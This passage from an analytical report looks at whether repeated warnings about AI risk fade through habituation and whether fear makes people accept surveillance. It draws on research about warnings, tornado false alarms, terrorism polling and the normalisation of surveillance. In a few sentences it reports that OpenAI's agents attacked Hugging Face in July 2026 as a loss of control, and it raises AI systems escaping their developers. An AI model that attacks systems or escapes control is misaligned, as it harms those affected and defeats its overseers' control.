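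Some of that decline may have causes other than habituation. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. They may also have wanted to finish quickly. But this was equally true of both groups, so the difference of 21 percentage points at the end must come from how the warnings looked. Repetition without variety seems to make people less careful, even when they know what they should do.

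Habituation can also spread to similar messages. *The Fog of Warnings*, which combined two field experiments with brain imaging, found that people who habituate to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them. This may happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. If the same applies to news, readers could respond less to warnings about AI without having seen many of them, because those warnings look like other alarming headlines about technology.

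The experiments make it plausible that people pay less attention to the tenth headline than to the first, but they are much weaker evidence that people stop demanding oversight. Students tapped past a warning box within seconds, whereas people who want an inspector for AI companies have usually thought about it and may keep wanting one without feeling any alarm.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Warnings about a mortal danger may hold people's attention better than boxes on a phone. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government sent air-raid alerts through a smartphone app. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million devices to measure how people moved in the minutes after more than 3,000 of these alerts.

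People's movement rose sharply after an alert in March and April, but much less by July to September. The researchers considered several explanations other than people taking alerts less seriously. If people had learned to shelter below ground, their phones should have recorded a descent, but the change in altitude after an alert had shrunk to roughly zero. People might instead have learned to shelter indoors behind two walls, but then those away from home should still have hurried, and their response faded too.

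To test whether false alarms led people to discount warnings, Van Dijcke and colleagues compared places with many recent false alarms to places with few. The response faded about equally in both. It faded more where people had spent longer under alarm in the previous three weeks, which led the researchers to attribute the decline to fatigue. They estimate that 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties would not have occurred if people had kept responding as they did at first.

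This is strong evidence that a response can fade even when the danger is real and the warnings are fairly accurate, but it doesn't establish that habituation was the cause. Running to a shelter several times a week is exhausting, and people also have to work and sleep. They may also have learned that even when an alert for a whole region was true, any one person had only a small chance of being hit. If so, they responded less because they thought their own risk was low, not because they doubted the government's accuracy.

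The response could also be revived. On days when the government issued special nationwide warnings about Russian operations, as it did around Independence Day, people moved about 50% more after local alerts than after similar alerts in the same period. People who had habituated would react this way to a changed stimulus, but so would people who were weighing the risk carefully, because the special warnings gave them credible new information.

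### Tornadoes that never came

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that people discount warnings after repeated false alarms. They track these with the false-alarm ratio, the share of forecast events that don't happen. For American tornado warnings, it is about 75%.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, even after accounting for differences such as storm strength. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

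Later studies disagree, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties from tornadoes, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common |
| Trainor and colleagues | Survey of 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings | Actual false-alarm ratios predicted protective action, but not how common people thought false alarms were |
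| Ripberger and colleagues | Trust in the weather service and intended response | False alarms lowered trust, which lowered the intention to respond |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states | Actual false-alarm ratios did not predict protective action |

The last of these, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), also found something strange, that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to report having taken protective action. The researchers concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown. But about 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average false alarm ratio was close to 88%. So few people lived under accurate warnings that the surveys had limited ability to detect the effect of accuracy.

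Discounting alone does not easily explain the findings of Trainor et al. (2015). People who discount a warner should have some idea of the warner's record, but people in counties with many false alarms did not perceive more of them than people elsewhere. They might have learned from the false alarms without being able to report how common they were, or those counties might differ in some other way that affects whether people take shelter.

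People who stay put during a tornado may have heard and believed the warning, though officials and broadcasters often infer complacency from the death toll. After the tornadoes of 2011, the forecaster James Spann had "no doubt" that false alarms had killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, checked this kind of inference by interviewing 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Most of the deaths had occurred in manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews could not include people who ignored the warning and died.

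A person who has done nothing about a warning that AI could cause human extinction may be complacent, or may not know what one person could do about it.

### Fear of terrorism after 2001

Tornado and air-raid warnings end within hours. Terrorism is a closer comparison for AI because governments presented it as a danger that would last for many years.

From 2002 to 2011 the United States government published a five-level, colour-coded terrorism threat level. It moved between yellow and orange, briefly reached red for some flights, and never fell to the two lowest colours. After years of these alerts and several failed bombings, Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults were very or somewhat worried that there would soon be another attack. That was little different from before, even though an alert that never switches off should be ideal for producing habituation. Pew measured general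 worry, so the result doesn't show whether travellers still paid attention when the colour changed, which is where habituation would appear first.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart collected many such polls. In *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy*, they saw several reasons why fear should have declined after 2001 but found little sign that it had. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that just after the 2001 attacks more than 70% of Americans thought another attack with many deaths was likely in the near future, and that the figure was much the same years later. According to HSToday's report on their research, worry about becoming a victim jumped to 58% after the 2001 attacks, fell within months, and then never fell much further. Later attacks produced similar spikes.

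Other measures did decline. *Fewest Numbers of Americans Concerned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Security Magazine, 2012) reports that fewer Americans called international terrorism a "critical" threat in the 2012 Chicago Council Survey than at any time since the attacks, although a majority were still worried. *Terrorism In the American Psyche* (Mueller and Stewart, 2015) adds that economic problems often displaced terrorism as a daily concern. Salience, the priority people want government to give an issue, can therefore fall sharply while belief in the danger holds steady.

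These polls count against any general rule that people stop fearing a danger after hearing about it for years. But something other than the warnings may have kept people afraid. Attacks continued, including those in Paris and San Bernardino in 2015, and Mueller and Stewart think people stayed afraid because they believed Islamist terrorists belonged to a large, hostile, international conspiracy. Mueller (2018) also argues that people choose which threats to fear, and that many attempts to alarm them fail. People who fear AI have no comparable enemy in mind, unless they think of China or of AI agents that have escaped control.

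### Fear without anything to do

Research on fear appeals, which are messages that use fear to change behaviour, helps explain avoidance. In a model published in 1992, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that the effect of fear depends on whether people think they can do anything useful. Those who think they can will deal with the danger, while those who feel helpless deal with their fear instead, by denying the threat or not thinking about it.

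The evidence supports the hopeful half of this model better than the other half. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour as intended, and they worked better when they included something people could do. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired. However, most of these experiments tested a brief exposure, and people may cope less well with years of frightening messages.

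Climate change is a closer comparison, because the danger is global and an individual can do little about it. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most. When participants could have trees planted by doing a tedious task, none of the interventions made them do more of it, and some made them do less.

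The reaction to Coxon's resignation post was similar. Sharing a frightening message takes a second and feels like a response, while pressing for independent checks on AI developers takes much longer, and most people aren't sure how to begin.

### Have AI's critics cried wolf?

The journalist Kevin Roose said at a conference in late 2024 that people start to discount predictions of disaster when companies keep releasing AI systems and no disaster follows.

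In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include the age of famine that the New Republic announced in 1964 and the claim in the early 1970s that the world could not sustain four billion people. He argues that only nuclear war has ever posed a real existential threat, and that it left people in the habit of imagining that science will destroy humanity. In his view, the internet rewards people who tell frightening stories, and he worries that this will lead to laws that hold back the economy and hurt the poor more than the rich.

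His list is a weak basis for predictions about AI because he chose only warnings that failed. The famine forecasters of 1964 were also different people, with different evidence, from the researchers who now warn about AI. One of his examples also counts against him. He mentions a pundit who predicted in 2019 that tens of millions would die quickly in the next pandemic, and notes that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. The pundit's number was wrong, but anyone who ignored the warning because of it would have been badly prepared for 2020.

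People who defend the AI warnings reply that hardly anyone made a specific prediction that has since failed. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement of 2023 gave a date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Critics often mention that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, but the company's stated worry was misuse, such as fake news, not the end of the world.

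Another reply is that a danger people have averted looks the same afterwards as one that never existed. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that there had been nothing to fear.

These replies rebut the charge of repeated false prediction, but some warners did give people reason to make it. In 2023 a few campaigners proposed severe restrictions on models no larger than ones that companies had already released without catastrophe. Many listeners will hear a call for precaution as a prediction, even though it isn't one. Lim and colleagues describe a similar problem with tornadoes, where some residents count any watch, warning or siren as a false alarm unless they can see a tornado. People may likewise judge AI warnings by whether their own chatbot seems dangerous, whatever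 the warners claimed.

The charge was also easier to make in 2024 than it is now. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of loss of control that researchers had described, though far less severe than extinction. It doesn't prove that AI will kill everyone, but anyone who discounts these warnings because nothing has ever happened is out of date. If another ten years pass without AI that could overpower humanity, the sceptics will have a much better case.

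### Which AI warnings are likely to fade

People's response to a warning fades fastest when the warning is frequent and always looks the same. The major AI warnings have instead come months apart, from different people, and often alongside a new incident. Habituation should be weakest under these conditions, because a pause lets the response recover and a new speaker or event changes the stimulus. This might help explain why Coxon's post drew so many more views than Mrinank Sharma's did seven months earlier, although the summer's incidents could explain it just as well.

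Everyday coverage is more repetitive. Headlines about a resigning researcher, a percentage chance of doom or a comparison with nuclear weapons are hard to tell apart, and they appear among many other alarming stories about technology. A reader could easily stop reacting to such headlines and still be shaken by a real attack.

People are more likely to discount warnings with near dates. Amodei said that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so the public can check his warning by September 2027. If no takeover has happened by then, he would lose credibility with people who remember only the date, even though this would not refute his claim, which was about a possible capability and not a certain event. Listeners can also discount a company head for reasons unrelated to his record, such as his interest in making his products sound powerful.

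In Ukraine and in the app store, people had to do something inconvenient in response to every warning. Most people have to do almost nothing in response to warnings about AI, so they have little reason to tire of obeying them. But people who are frightened and have nothing to do about it are more likely to avoid the subject. Sanders's bill and the votes on data centres gave some Americans a way to act, though most warnings don't include one. The experience with terrorism suggests that people with no way to act might keep telling pollsters for years that AI is dangerous, while ranking other problems higher when they vote.

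## Whether a sense of threat makes people accept surveillance

People who stay afraid of a danger and don't know what to do about it can still let the government act. Accepting surveillance takes little effort, since they only have to tolerate someone watching them or others. The fourth step of the causal chain is that they accept more surveillance as the threat grows. Most of the evidence is about terrorism, and much of it comes from the United States after September 2001.

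### Trading liberty for security

The usual explanation is the trade-off model. It assumes that people want both liberty and security, that having more of one means having less of the other, and that they give up liberty when they feel threatened. In a simple version, a person accepts a surveillance measure when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is how likely they think an attack is, *r* is the share of the danger they think the measure would remove, *H* is the harm an attack would do, and *c* is what they would lose in privacy and freedom. A greater threat raises *p* and makes the measure more attractive, but only if *r* is above zero. Someone who thinks cameras never stop bombers has no reason to want more cameras after a bombing. The cost also depends on whom the person expects the authorities to watch.

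Critics object that liberty and security don't have to conflict. Locked cockpit doors protect passengers without reducing their privacy, and surveillance can invade people's privacy without making them safer. In *Surveillance, Privacy and Security*, a 2017 collection of research on citizens' views, Friedewald, Burgess and colleagues question whether people trade liberty for security at all. A survey can also create the trade-off by offering only two answers, one for security and one for liberty.

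*Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli-Esposti, 2025) describes a study of how people judge surveillance when they have time to think about it. Roughly 200 people in each of nine European countries spent a day watching short films, discussing them in small groups and voting on keypads. Each country considered two of three technologies: smart cameras, smartphone location tracking, and deep packet inspection, which lets governments and companies read internet traffic. The researchers measured how effective and how intrusive people thought each technology was, to represent the supposed trade between security and privacy. They found that participants did not make this trade. Support depended on whether people thought the security agencies were trustworthy.

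The fieldwork is about a decade older than the article, and its conditions were unusually calm. Participants received a balanced booklet and had a day to discuss it, which the public would not get after an attack. The summits also didn't vary the level of threat, so they are better evidence about how people judge surveillance than about whether fear changes their judgement.

### What Americans accepted after September 2001

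Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, used a telephone survey of just under 1,500 Americans from between November 2001 and January 2002. On a series of issues, respondents chose between a statement favouring security and one favouring civil liberties. Those who were very concerned about another terrorist attack chose civil liberties 53% of the time on average, compared with 69% for those who were not very concerned. After adjusting for trust in government, political views, age and other differences, the share of choices favouring civil liberties fell by about 5 percentage points with each step up a four-point scale of concern.

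Support depended heavily on the measure. About 54% chose security over liberty on national identity cards, 35% on wiretapping and 18% on racial profiling.

The survey's results produced nearly opposite headlines, though people's answers changed little between the two rounds of interviews. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reported that 84% of Americans were concerned about a future attack but most would not give up civil liberties to prevent one. The researchers interviewed 679 of the same people again in 2003, and beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* presented the public as willing to compromise. Threat made people more favourable to security measures, but many still opposed them. *The clash between security and liberty in the US response to terror*, a review of American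 polling, also rejects the claim that the public readily gives up civil liberties for security.

### Threat, anxiety and anger

A person can think an attack is likely without feeling afraid. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured the two reactions separately in a telephone survey of 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat mainly by asking how concerned people were about another attack on the country, and anxiety mainly by asking how often they had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. The two had a correlation of 0.57, but perceived threat was much more common than anxiety.

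The table shows how support differed between people with low and high levels of each. The researchers calculated these differences for a politically moderate white man, holding his other characteristics constant.

| Policy | Overall support | Effect of high threat | Effect of high anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| More military action, even with significant US casualties | 72% | +21 points | −14 points |
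| A national identity card | 56% | +24 points | +9 points, not statistically significant |
| Monitoring ordinary Americans' phone calls and emails | 31% | +16 points | +7 points, not statistically significant |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans in the US | 29% | +23 points | +1 point, not statistically significant |

Threat and anxiety had opposite effects on support for war, but not on support for surveillance. Huddy and colleagues explain that anxious people avoid risks, and a war might provoke another attack on them, while surveillance seemed to carry no such danger. The researchers had thought anxiety might increase support for surveillance as a precaution, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

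Perceived threat affected support for identity cards and for monitoring calls and emails more than any other factor measured, including party and ideology. But only 31% of Americans wanted the government to monitor ordinary people's communications. A 16-point difference around such a low average means most highly threatened people were probably still opposed.

Neither survey shows that threat was the cause. For example, people who already favour strong government may be quicker to see threats. Huddy and colleagues adjusted for authoritarian values, which they measured by asking whether people preferred children to be obedient or creative, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between respondents.

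Other researchers disagree about which emotion matters. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, which covers public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, finds that political anxiety increases support for protective policies, including some that could harm democracy. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people in total, in which anger was the main reason attitudes shifted after terrorism. The shifts were fairly narrow, so they may not extend to every kind of surveillance.

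If anger matters most, warnings about AI could affect people differently from warnings about terrorism, because people who fear AI usually have no comparable enemy to be angry with. Coxon's post was an exception, since his readers could blame the AI companies.

### When governments give security as the reason

Governments usually justify surveillance by saying it will keep people safe. The International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, included two that help test whether this justification persuades people. One was whether the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged on the internet. The other referred to measures taken "in the name of national security" and was about whether the government should be able to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge.

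Researchers compared how 22,443 people in 29 countries, interviewed between 2015 and 2018, answered two versions of a question about surveillance, only one of which mentioned national security. About 33% were more favourable to surveillance when the question mentioned national security, 20% were less favourable, and 47% gave the same answer to both. Mentioning national security raised support most in liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway. In Hungary, India and Turkey, it lowered support. The researchers suggest that in less democratic countries, "national security" may make people think of the government's domestic opponents rather than foreign attackers.

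The comparison is large, but it is not an experiment. The questions described different kinds of surveillance, and everyone heard them in the same order. Secretly collecting information about anyone at all may sound especially alarming in a country where officials use such information against their critics. If so, that wording, rather than the mention of security, could explain some of the difference between countries. The answers also came from a single interview, so they can't show whether hearing security justifications for years makes people more accepting of surveillance.

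People's answers can change even within one conversation. In *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, Davis and Silver answered some choices with an argument for the other side. Of those who supported detaining suspected non-citizens indefinitely, 42% moved towards civil liberties when the interviewer said innocent people might be locked up. Of those who opposed it, 43% moved towards security when told that detention might prevent crimes. A survey taken just after a frightening speech may therefore record an opinion that the next speech would reverse.

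In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues studied a very different danger, the Covid-19 pandemic, using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Their evidence about cause is stronger than an ordinary survey's because they used experiments and differences in people's exposure to the disease. People who worried more about health were more willing to give up rights. A typical increase in worry (one standard deviation) raised that willingness by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese respondent.

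This suggests that the effect is not limited to terrorism or to having an enemy. But in the pandemic, people could also easily see how restrictions might help, since staying apart slows infection. It is much less obvious how monitoring the public would stop an AI system from escaping its developer.

### How long the effect lasts

Huddy and colleagues found that perceived threat and anxiety fell fairly quickly in the last months of 2001 and then levelled off, while support for the government's security policies stayed the same until their survey ended in March 2002.

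Davis and Silver followed their panel for longer. In the first interviews, 61% of people gave the civil-liberties answer to most of the questions. That share had barely changed by the first half of 2003 but reached 65% in the second half of 2004. People who were more concerned about another attack tended to support civil liberties less, but this link weakened, with a correlation of −0.24 in the first interviews, −0.22 in the second and −0.13 in the third.

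Polls over a longer period show a similar change. In April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing, 53% of Americans with an opinion thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By March 1996, the share had fallen to 32%. Pew Research Center found that 55% of all adults held this view in September 2001 and 35% did not. In 2011, 40% did and 54% did not. Excluding the undecided, as the 1990s figures do, the share fell from 61% to 43%.

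Support fell a long way in the decade after September 2001 but remained above its 1996 level. Continuing attacks abroad might explain why it didn't fall further, or people might have grown used to the new measures, but these polls can't distinguish between the two. They do count against the idea that people accept more and more surveillance the longer a government warns them about terrorism. Support fell even though the government kept issuing warnings and, by 2011, most people had known about the danger for ten years.

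Trust in government fell much faster than support for security measures did. In March 2001, 30% of Americans trusted the government to do what was right most of the time or nearly always. That share rose to 65% soon after the September 11 attacks, then fell to 49% by December. The surge in trust may have made people more willing to accept new powers while Congress was passing them.

### What changed after Snowden's disclosures

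In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists secret documents about its surveillance. The documents showed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans not suspected of anything. The disclosure was a rare test of how people react when they learn that surveillance goes much further than they knew.

In a poll days after the first reports, Pew found that 56% of Americans considered it acceptable for the agency to track phone records to investigate terrorism, and 41% did not. Opinion then turned as more reports appeared. In July, 50% approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 40% approved and 53% disapproved.

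Pew also asks whether people are more concerned that anti-terrorism policies have gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country. In July 2013, 47% said too far and 35% said not far enough. This was the first time since Pew began asking in 2004 that more people said too far. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, 28% said too far and 56% said not far enough.

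*From Big Brother to terrorism* (Dobrontei, 2019), a British thesis on attitudes to surveillance, describes the same pattern in earlier research, with support rising after attacks and concern growing after Snowden's leaks. Twelve years of warnings had evidently not made Americans indifferent to government surveillance, but their objections did not last after new attacks.

The Snowden case also shows why a lack of complaint is hard to interpret. Before June 2013, Americans could not object to a programme they didn't know about. Public acceptance of monitoring means little unless people have a reasonable idea of what it involves. Even after they learn about it, many may tolerate it out of resignation.

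### The missing experiment on AI

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have tested whether warnings about AI make people more willing to accept monitoring of AI users, identity checks, or tracking of the chips and data centres needed to train large models. The effect could resemble that of terrorism, but it could also be much weaker or apply to different measures.

A framing experiment can test whether a sense of threat makes people accept surveillance. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same thing and compare the groups' opinions. In a chapter of the collection by Friedewald and colleagues, Belgian researchers Hans Vermeersch and Evelien De Pauw report using this method to study acceptance of new security technologies.

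For AI, one group could read an article warning that advanced systems might escape human control. Other groups could read that terrorists might use chatbots to design a virus, or that China might win the AI race. A comparison group would read a neutral article about AI. Everyone would then say whether they supported each of these measures:

- scanning users' conversations with chatbots and reporting suspicious ones to the police
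- checking people's identity before they use the most powerful models
- tracking who buys large amounts of computing power
- placing inspectors inside AI companies
- giving an independent body the power to check whoever does the monitoring.

The terrorism research suggests people would want surveillance of whoever seemed dangerous. If so, the article about terrorists should raise support for scanning conversations, while the article about systems escaping control should raise support for inspectors. If every article raised support for every measure, fear would have a more general effect, and warnings about AI companies could increase surveillance of the public.

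This would still measure only a brief reaction. To test the claim about years of warnings, researchers would have to send some people an article every month for a year or more, send others one article or none, and then ask everyone the same questions again. If the claim is right, those who read the most warnings should become more accepting of monitoring and less interested in checks on the people doing it.

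The experiment would need to be large. With support near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups requires about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

in each group. Many would also drop out. Fewer than half of the original participants took part in the second round of Davis and Silver's survey. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 3,400 people, or nearly 14,000 in total for the four articles, before the researchers added any groups to test repetition.

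### Trust, effectiveness and who is watched

The effect of threat depends on whether people trust those who will use the new powers. In the survey by Davis and Silver, Americans with little trust in the government were less willing to give up civil liberties, however threatened they felt. People who never trusted the government and did not feel threatened chose liberty about 67 to 72% of the time, compared with 46 to 50% for people who always trusted it and felt threatened.

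Trust also depends on who is in power. In early 2006, when George W. Bush was president, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats considered the National Security Agency's anti-terrorism surveillance acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, the figures were 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. The questions were not identical, but neither the wording alone nor a general change in how dangerous terrorism seemed would probably explain why Democrats became the more accepting party.

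The 29-country comparison seems to contradict this, because people who had voted for the governing party were no more responsive to the national-security justification than others. But voting for the governing party is a crude measure of trust in the country's security agencies. Dibb and colleagues measured that trust more directly by asking whether the agencies were competent, cared about citizens' welfare and avoided abusing their power.

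For AI, people would have to trust whoever did the monitoring, which might be a government, an AI company or an outside evaluator. If Jones is right that exaggerated warnings make people suspicious of the industry, repeating such warnings could make people less willing to accept monitoring by AI companies, though perhaps not by an inspector they considered independent.

People are also more likely to accept surveillance if they think it works. In the later rounds of the American panel, 62% thought the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the government's surveillance powers, would increase security, and 31% thought it would make little difference. But an attack can make surveillance seem less useful, because existing measures failed to prevent it. Dobrontei studied an online forum discussion after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when the British government was speeding up a new surveillance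 law. The themes included terrorists' ability to adapt and a contrast between older methods that worked and new ones that didn't. In the trade-off model, an attack can raise *p* and lower *r* at the same time, so its overall effect on acceptance is uncertain.

The same could happen after an AI incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some people might have concluded that AI needed closer monitoring. Others might have concluded that monitoring was useless, because one of the companies that knew most about AI had failed to prevent the attack.

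Finally, people judge surveillance differently if they expect to be its targets. Huddy and colleagues suggest that most Americans saw domestic surveillance as aimed at "guilty others". Some of the 20 young British adults Dobrontei interviewed felt they had nothing to hide because they obeyed the law and their personal information was ordinary. Groups that have experienced abuse by the authorities have less reason to feel safe. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* reports that African Americans were much less willing than other Americans to give up civil liberties for security. After adjusting for other differences, including how threatened people felt, African Americans still chose liberty about 8 percentage points more often than white Americans. *Democracy and Homeland Security* links this reluctance to experiences of civil rights abuses. Alsan and colleagues found that people disadvantaged by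 income, education or race were also less willing to give up rights during the pandemic.

People would therefore probably object least to inspecting AI companies or tracking very large purchases of computing power, because hardly anyone runs an AI company or buys thousands of chips. They would probably object more to scanning chatbot conversations, because many people use chatbots, often for private matters. But they might still support scanning if they pictured a terrorist asking how to make a virus rather than their own questions about their health or marriage.

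## How monitoring comes to seem ordinary once it is in place

Support for surveillance rises after an attack and later falls, but the cameras and databases usually stay. People then live with monitoring that they accepted while alarmed or were never asked about. Normalisation is when people come to take for granted a practice they once thought exceptional. Objections fade at this step in the causal chain.

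Normalisation is easy to confuse with habituation. A woman who walks past the same camera every day may stop noticing it, which is habituation. But if a friend points it out and she still thinks the council should take it down, she doesn't regard it as normal.

### Familiarity

In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) draw on an earlier essay that Selinger co-wrote to describe two ways that constant exposure to surveillance could change people's attitudes. In "unexceptional habituation", people see surveillance so often that it no longer seems worth thinking about critically. In "favorably disposed normalization", being watched inclines people to find surveillance acceptable or even desirable. Habituation is easy to find in interviews. Normalization would do more to weaken demand for oversight, but Hartzog and colleagues concede that nobody has settled whether it exists, how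 common it is or whether it carries over from one setting to another.

Hartzog and colleagues make an indirect case that monitoring comes to seem ordinary once it is in place. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and that false claims seem truer when repeated. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the psychologist Adam Bear suggest that when people judge what is normal, they mix up how common something is with how good it is. Surveillance might therefore come to seem more proper just by spreading. Hartzog and colleagues imagine two people who both think it unethical to use Facebook. The one who also considers it normal feels less uncomfortable, and so has less reason to quit.

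This is plausible, but the supporting research was mostly about other things, such as how people gradually come to like the person in the next seat, which is very different from approving of a police database.

Murakami Wood and Webster explain Britain's acceptance of street cameras mainly by what the cameras meant to people. People saw a camera as proof that the authorities were doing something about crime, and many imagined a helpful operator watching out for them. Television programmes used the footage as entertainment from early on, and viewers later learned from reality shows to enjoy watching strangers through a fixed lens. After two boys abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, footage of them leading him away increased demand for cameras. Yet the cameras had not prevented the murder, and the pictures misled police for some time about the killers' ages.

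If this account is right, many British people liked the cameras from the beginning, so Britain is a poor example of people slowly accepting something they had once opposed.

### Convenience and small steps

People also accept monitoring because it comes with something useful. Murakami Wood and Webster describe how British public services moved from paper to linked databases, which let people deal with the government from home and let officials tailor services to them. London's Oyster travel card recorded individual journeys, and planners could use the records to see which routes were crowded. Someone who depends on such a service has a reason to see its data collection as ordinary administration.

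The benefit of monitoring is usually easier to see than the drawback. In *Techno-securitisation of Everyday Life and Cultures of Surveillance-Apatheia*, Ellis analysed interviews with 31 adults in and around London. One mother knew that her supermarket tracked her purchases through a loyalty card because it sent her a magazine for parents. She thought this was good but also found it "a bit disconcerting" that somebody knew what was in her trolley.

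Hartzog and colleagues suggest how this kind of unease might disappear. People like to think that they act sensibly and freely, so if they feel unable to leave a service they distrust, they may justify staying by persuading themselves that privacy is overrated or already lost.

*Privacy Nicks* mainly argues that each small intrusion on privacy that lawmakers ignore makes the next one look less unusual. It calls these intrusions "nicks", and they carry little immediate risk, as with a neighbour's doorbell camera or a watch that records exercise. Lawmakers mostly act against "chops", which carry a significant and immediate risk of harm, and which people feel at once and may fight. Compared with chops, nicks tend to save the watcher less money and effort, give the watcher less power, challenge fewer customs, and affect fewer people or affect them less severely.

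This argument depends on whether people's baseline for what is ordinary moves as they get used to new practices. Suppose they tolerate anything up to 10% more intrusive than what they are used to, and then become fully used to the new practice. After eight steps at that limit, what seems ordinary is more than twice as intrusive as at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). If they get only halfway used to each new practice, doubling takes about 15 steps (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). But if their baseline never moves, they will refuse everything more than 10% above the starting point, however gradually a company or government approaches it. Nobody can really measure intrusiveness in percentages, but surveys can help to show whether people's baseline moves.

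In the United States, constitutional protection against searches depends partly on whether people have a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Hartzog and colleagues fear that surveillance lowers this expectation, which weakens the law and allows still more surveillance. They also argue that courts miss small intrusions because judges look for immediate harm, treat consent as permission and examine each act separately. According to *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, judges often decline to intervene when customs around a new technology have not yet formed, which leaves companies that profit from data to shape those customs.

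Hartzog and colleagues write that surveillance has only ever moved towards more exposure. British street cameras are a partial exception. Ellis cites figures from the campaign group Big Brother Watch showing that councils controlled 12.5% fewer cameras in 2016 than in 2012 and spent 57.3% less on installing them. Councils were also adopting more sophisticated digital systems, so people weren't necessarily less exposed. Still, the figures suggest that authorities can cut back monitoring even after it has become ordinary, probably more readily when money is short than when people protest.

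### New uses for old systems

Function creep is the spread of a system or power to purposes beyond the one that justified it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more narrowly as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each extension looks like a small addition, but together they turn the system into something different. Koops thinks critics who use the term are demanding a debate that the gradual change let everyone skip.

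Suppose a town installs cameras that read number plates so that it can charge for parking. The police then search the records for stolen cars, later for suspects' cars, and eventually for everyone who parked near a demonstration. The cameras haven't changed, but residents who agreed to pay for parking automatically never agreed to let the police know which demonstrations they attend.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because they are technically easy to change and bound up with politics. It objects that most accounts treat function creep as an exception. If the essay is right, people learn little about a system from its announced purpose. They would need to know what it could do with small modifications, and who could stop those modifications.

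*Surveillance Normalization* (2023) argues that testing and other Covid-19 controls could accustom people to government surveillance for purposes other than health, and that the police could use more of it against racial minorities, who already face unequal surveillance. The argument relies on psychological research about how people adapt. The warning is reasonable, but it does not measure what people accepted once the controls ended.

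Function creep doesn't require anyone's attitude to change. An official can find a new use for a database without the public knowing, and people may object strongly when they find out. Having many databases doesn't always make a new one seem ordinary. France already had plenty in 2008, when its government created EDVIGE, a database that would have covered people with positions of responsibility in organisations, clubs and societies. Murakami Wood and Webster report that it provoked demonstrations and a fierce campaign. The government withdrew the decree later that year.

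### When no alternative seems possible

People can also stop objecting because they can't picture life without the monitoring. Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, studied British reactions to Snowden's disclosures through 10 focus groups and 11 interviews with political activists in 2015. They borrowed "realism" from the writer Mark Fisher, who described a widespread sense, even among people who disliked capitalism, that it was the only workable system. In "surveillance realism", people are similarly uneasy about data collection but can't imagine how society could do without it.

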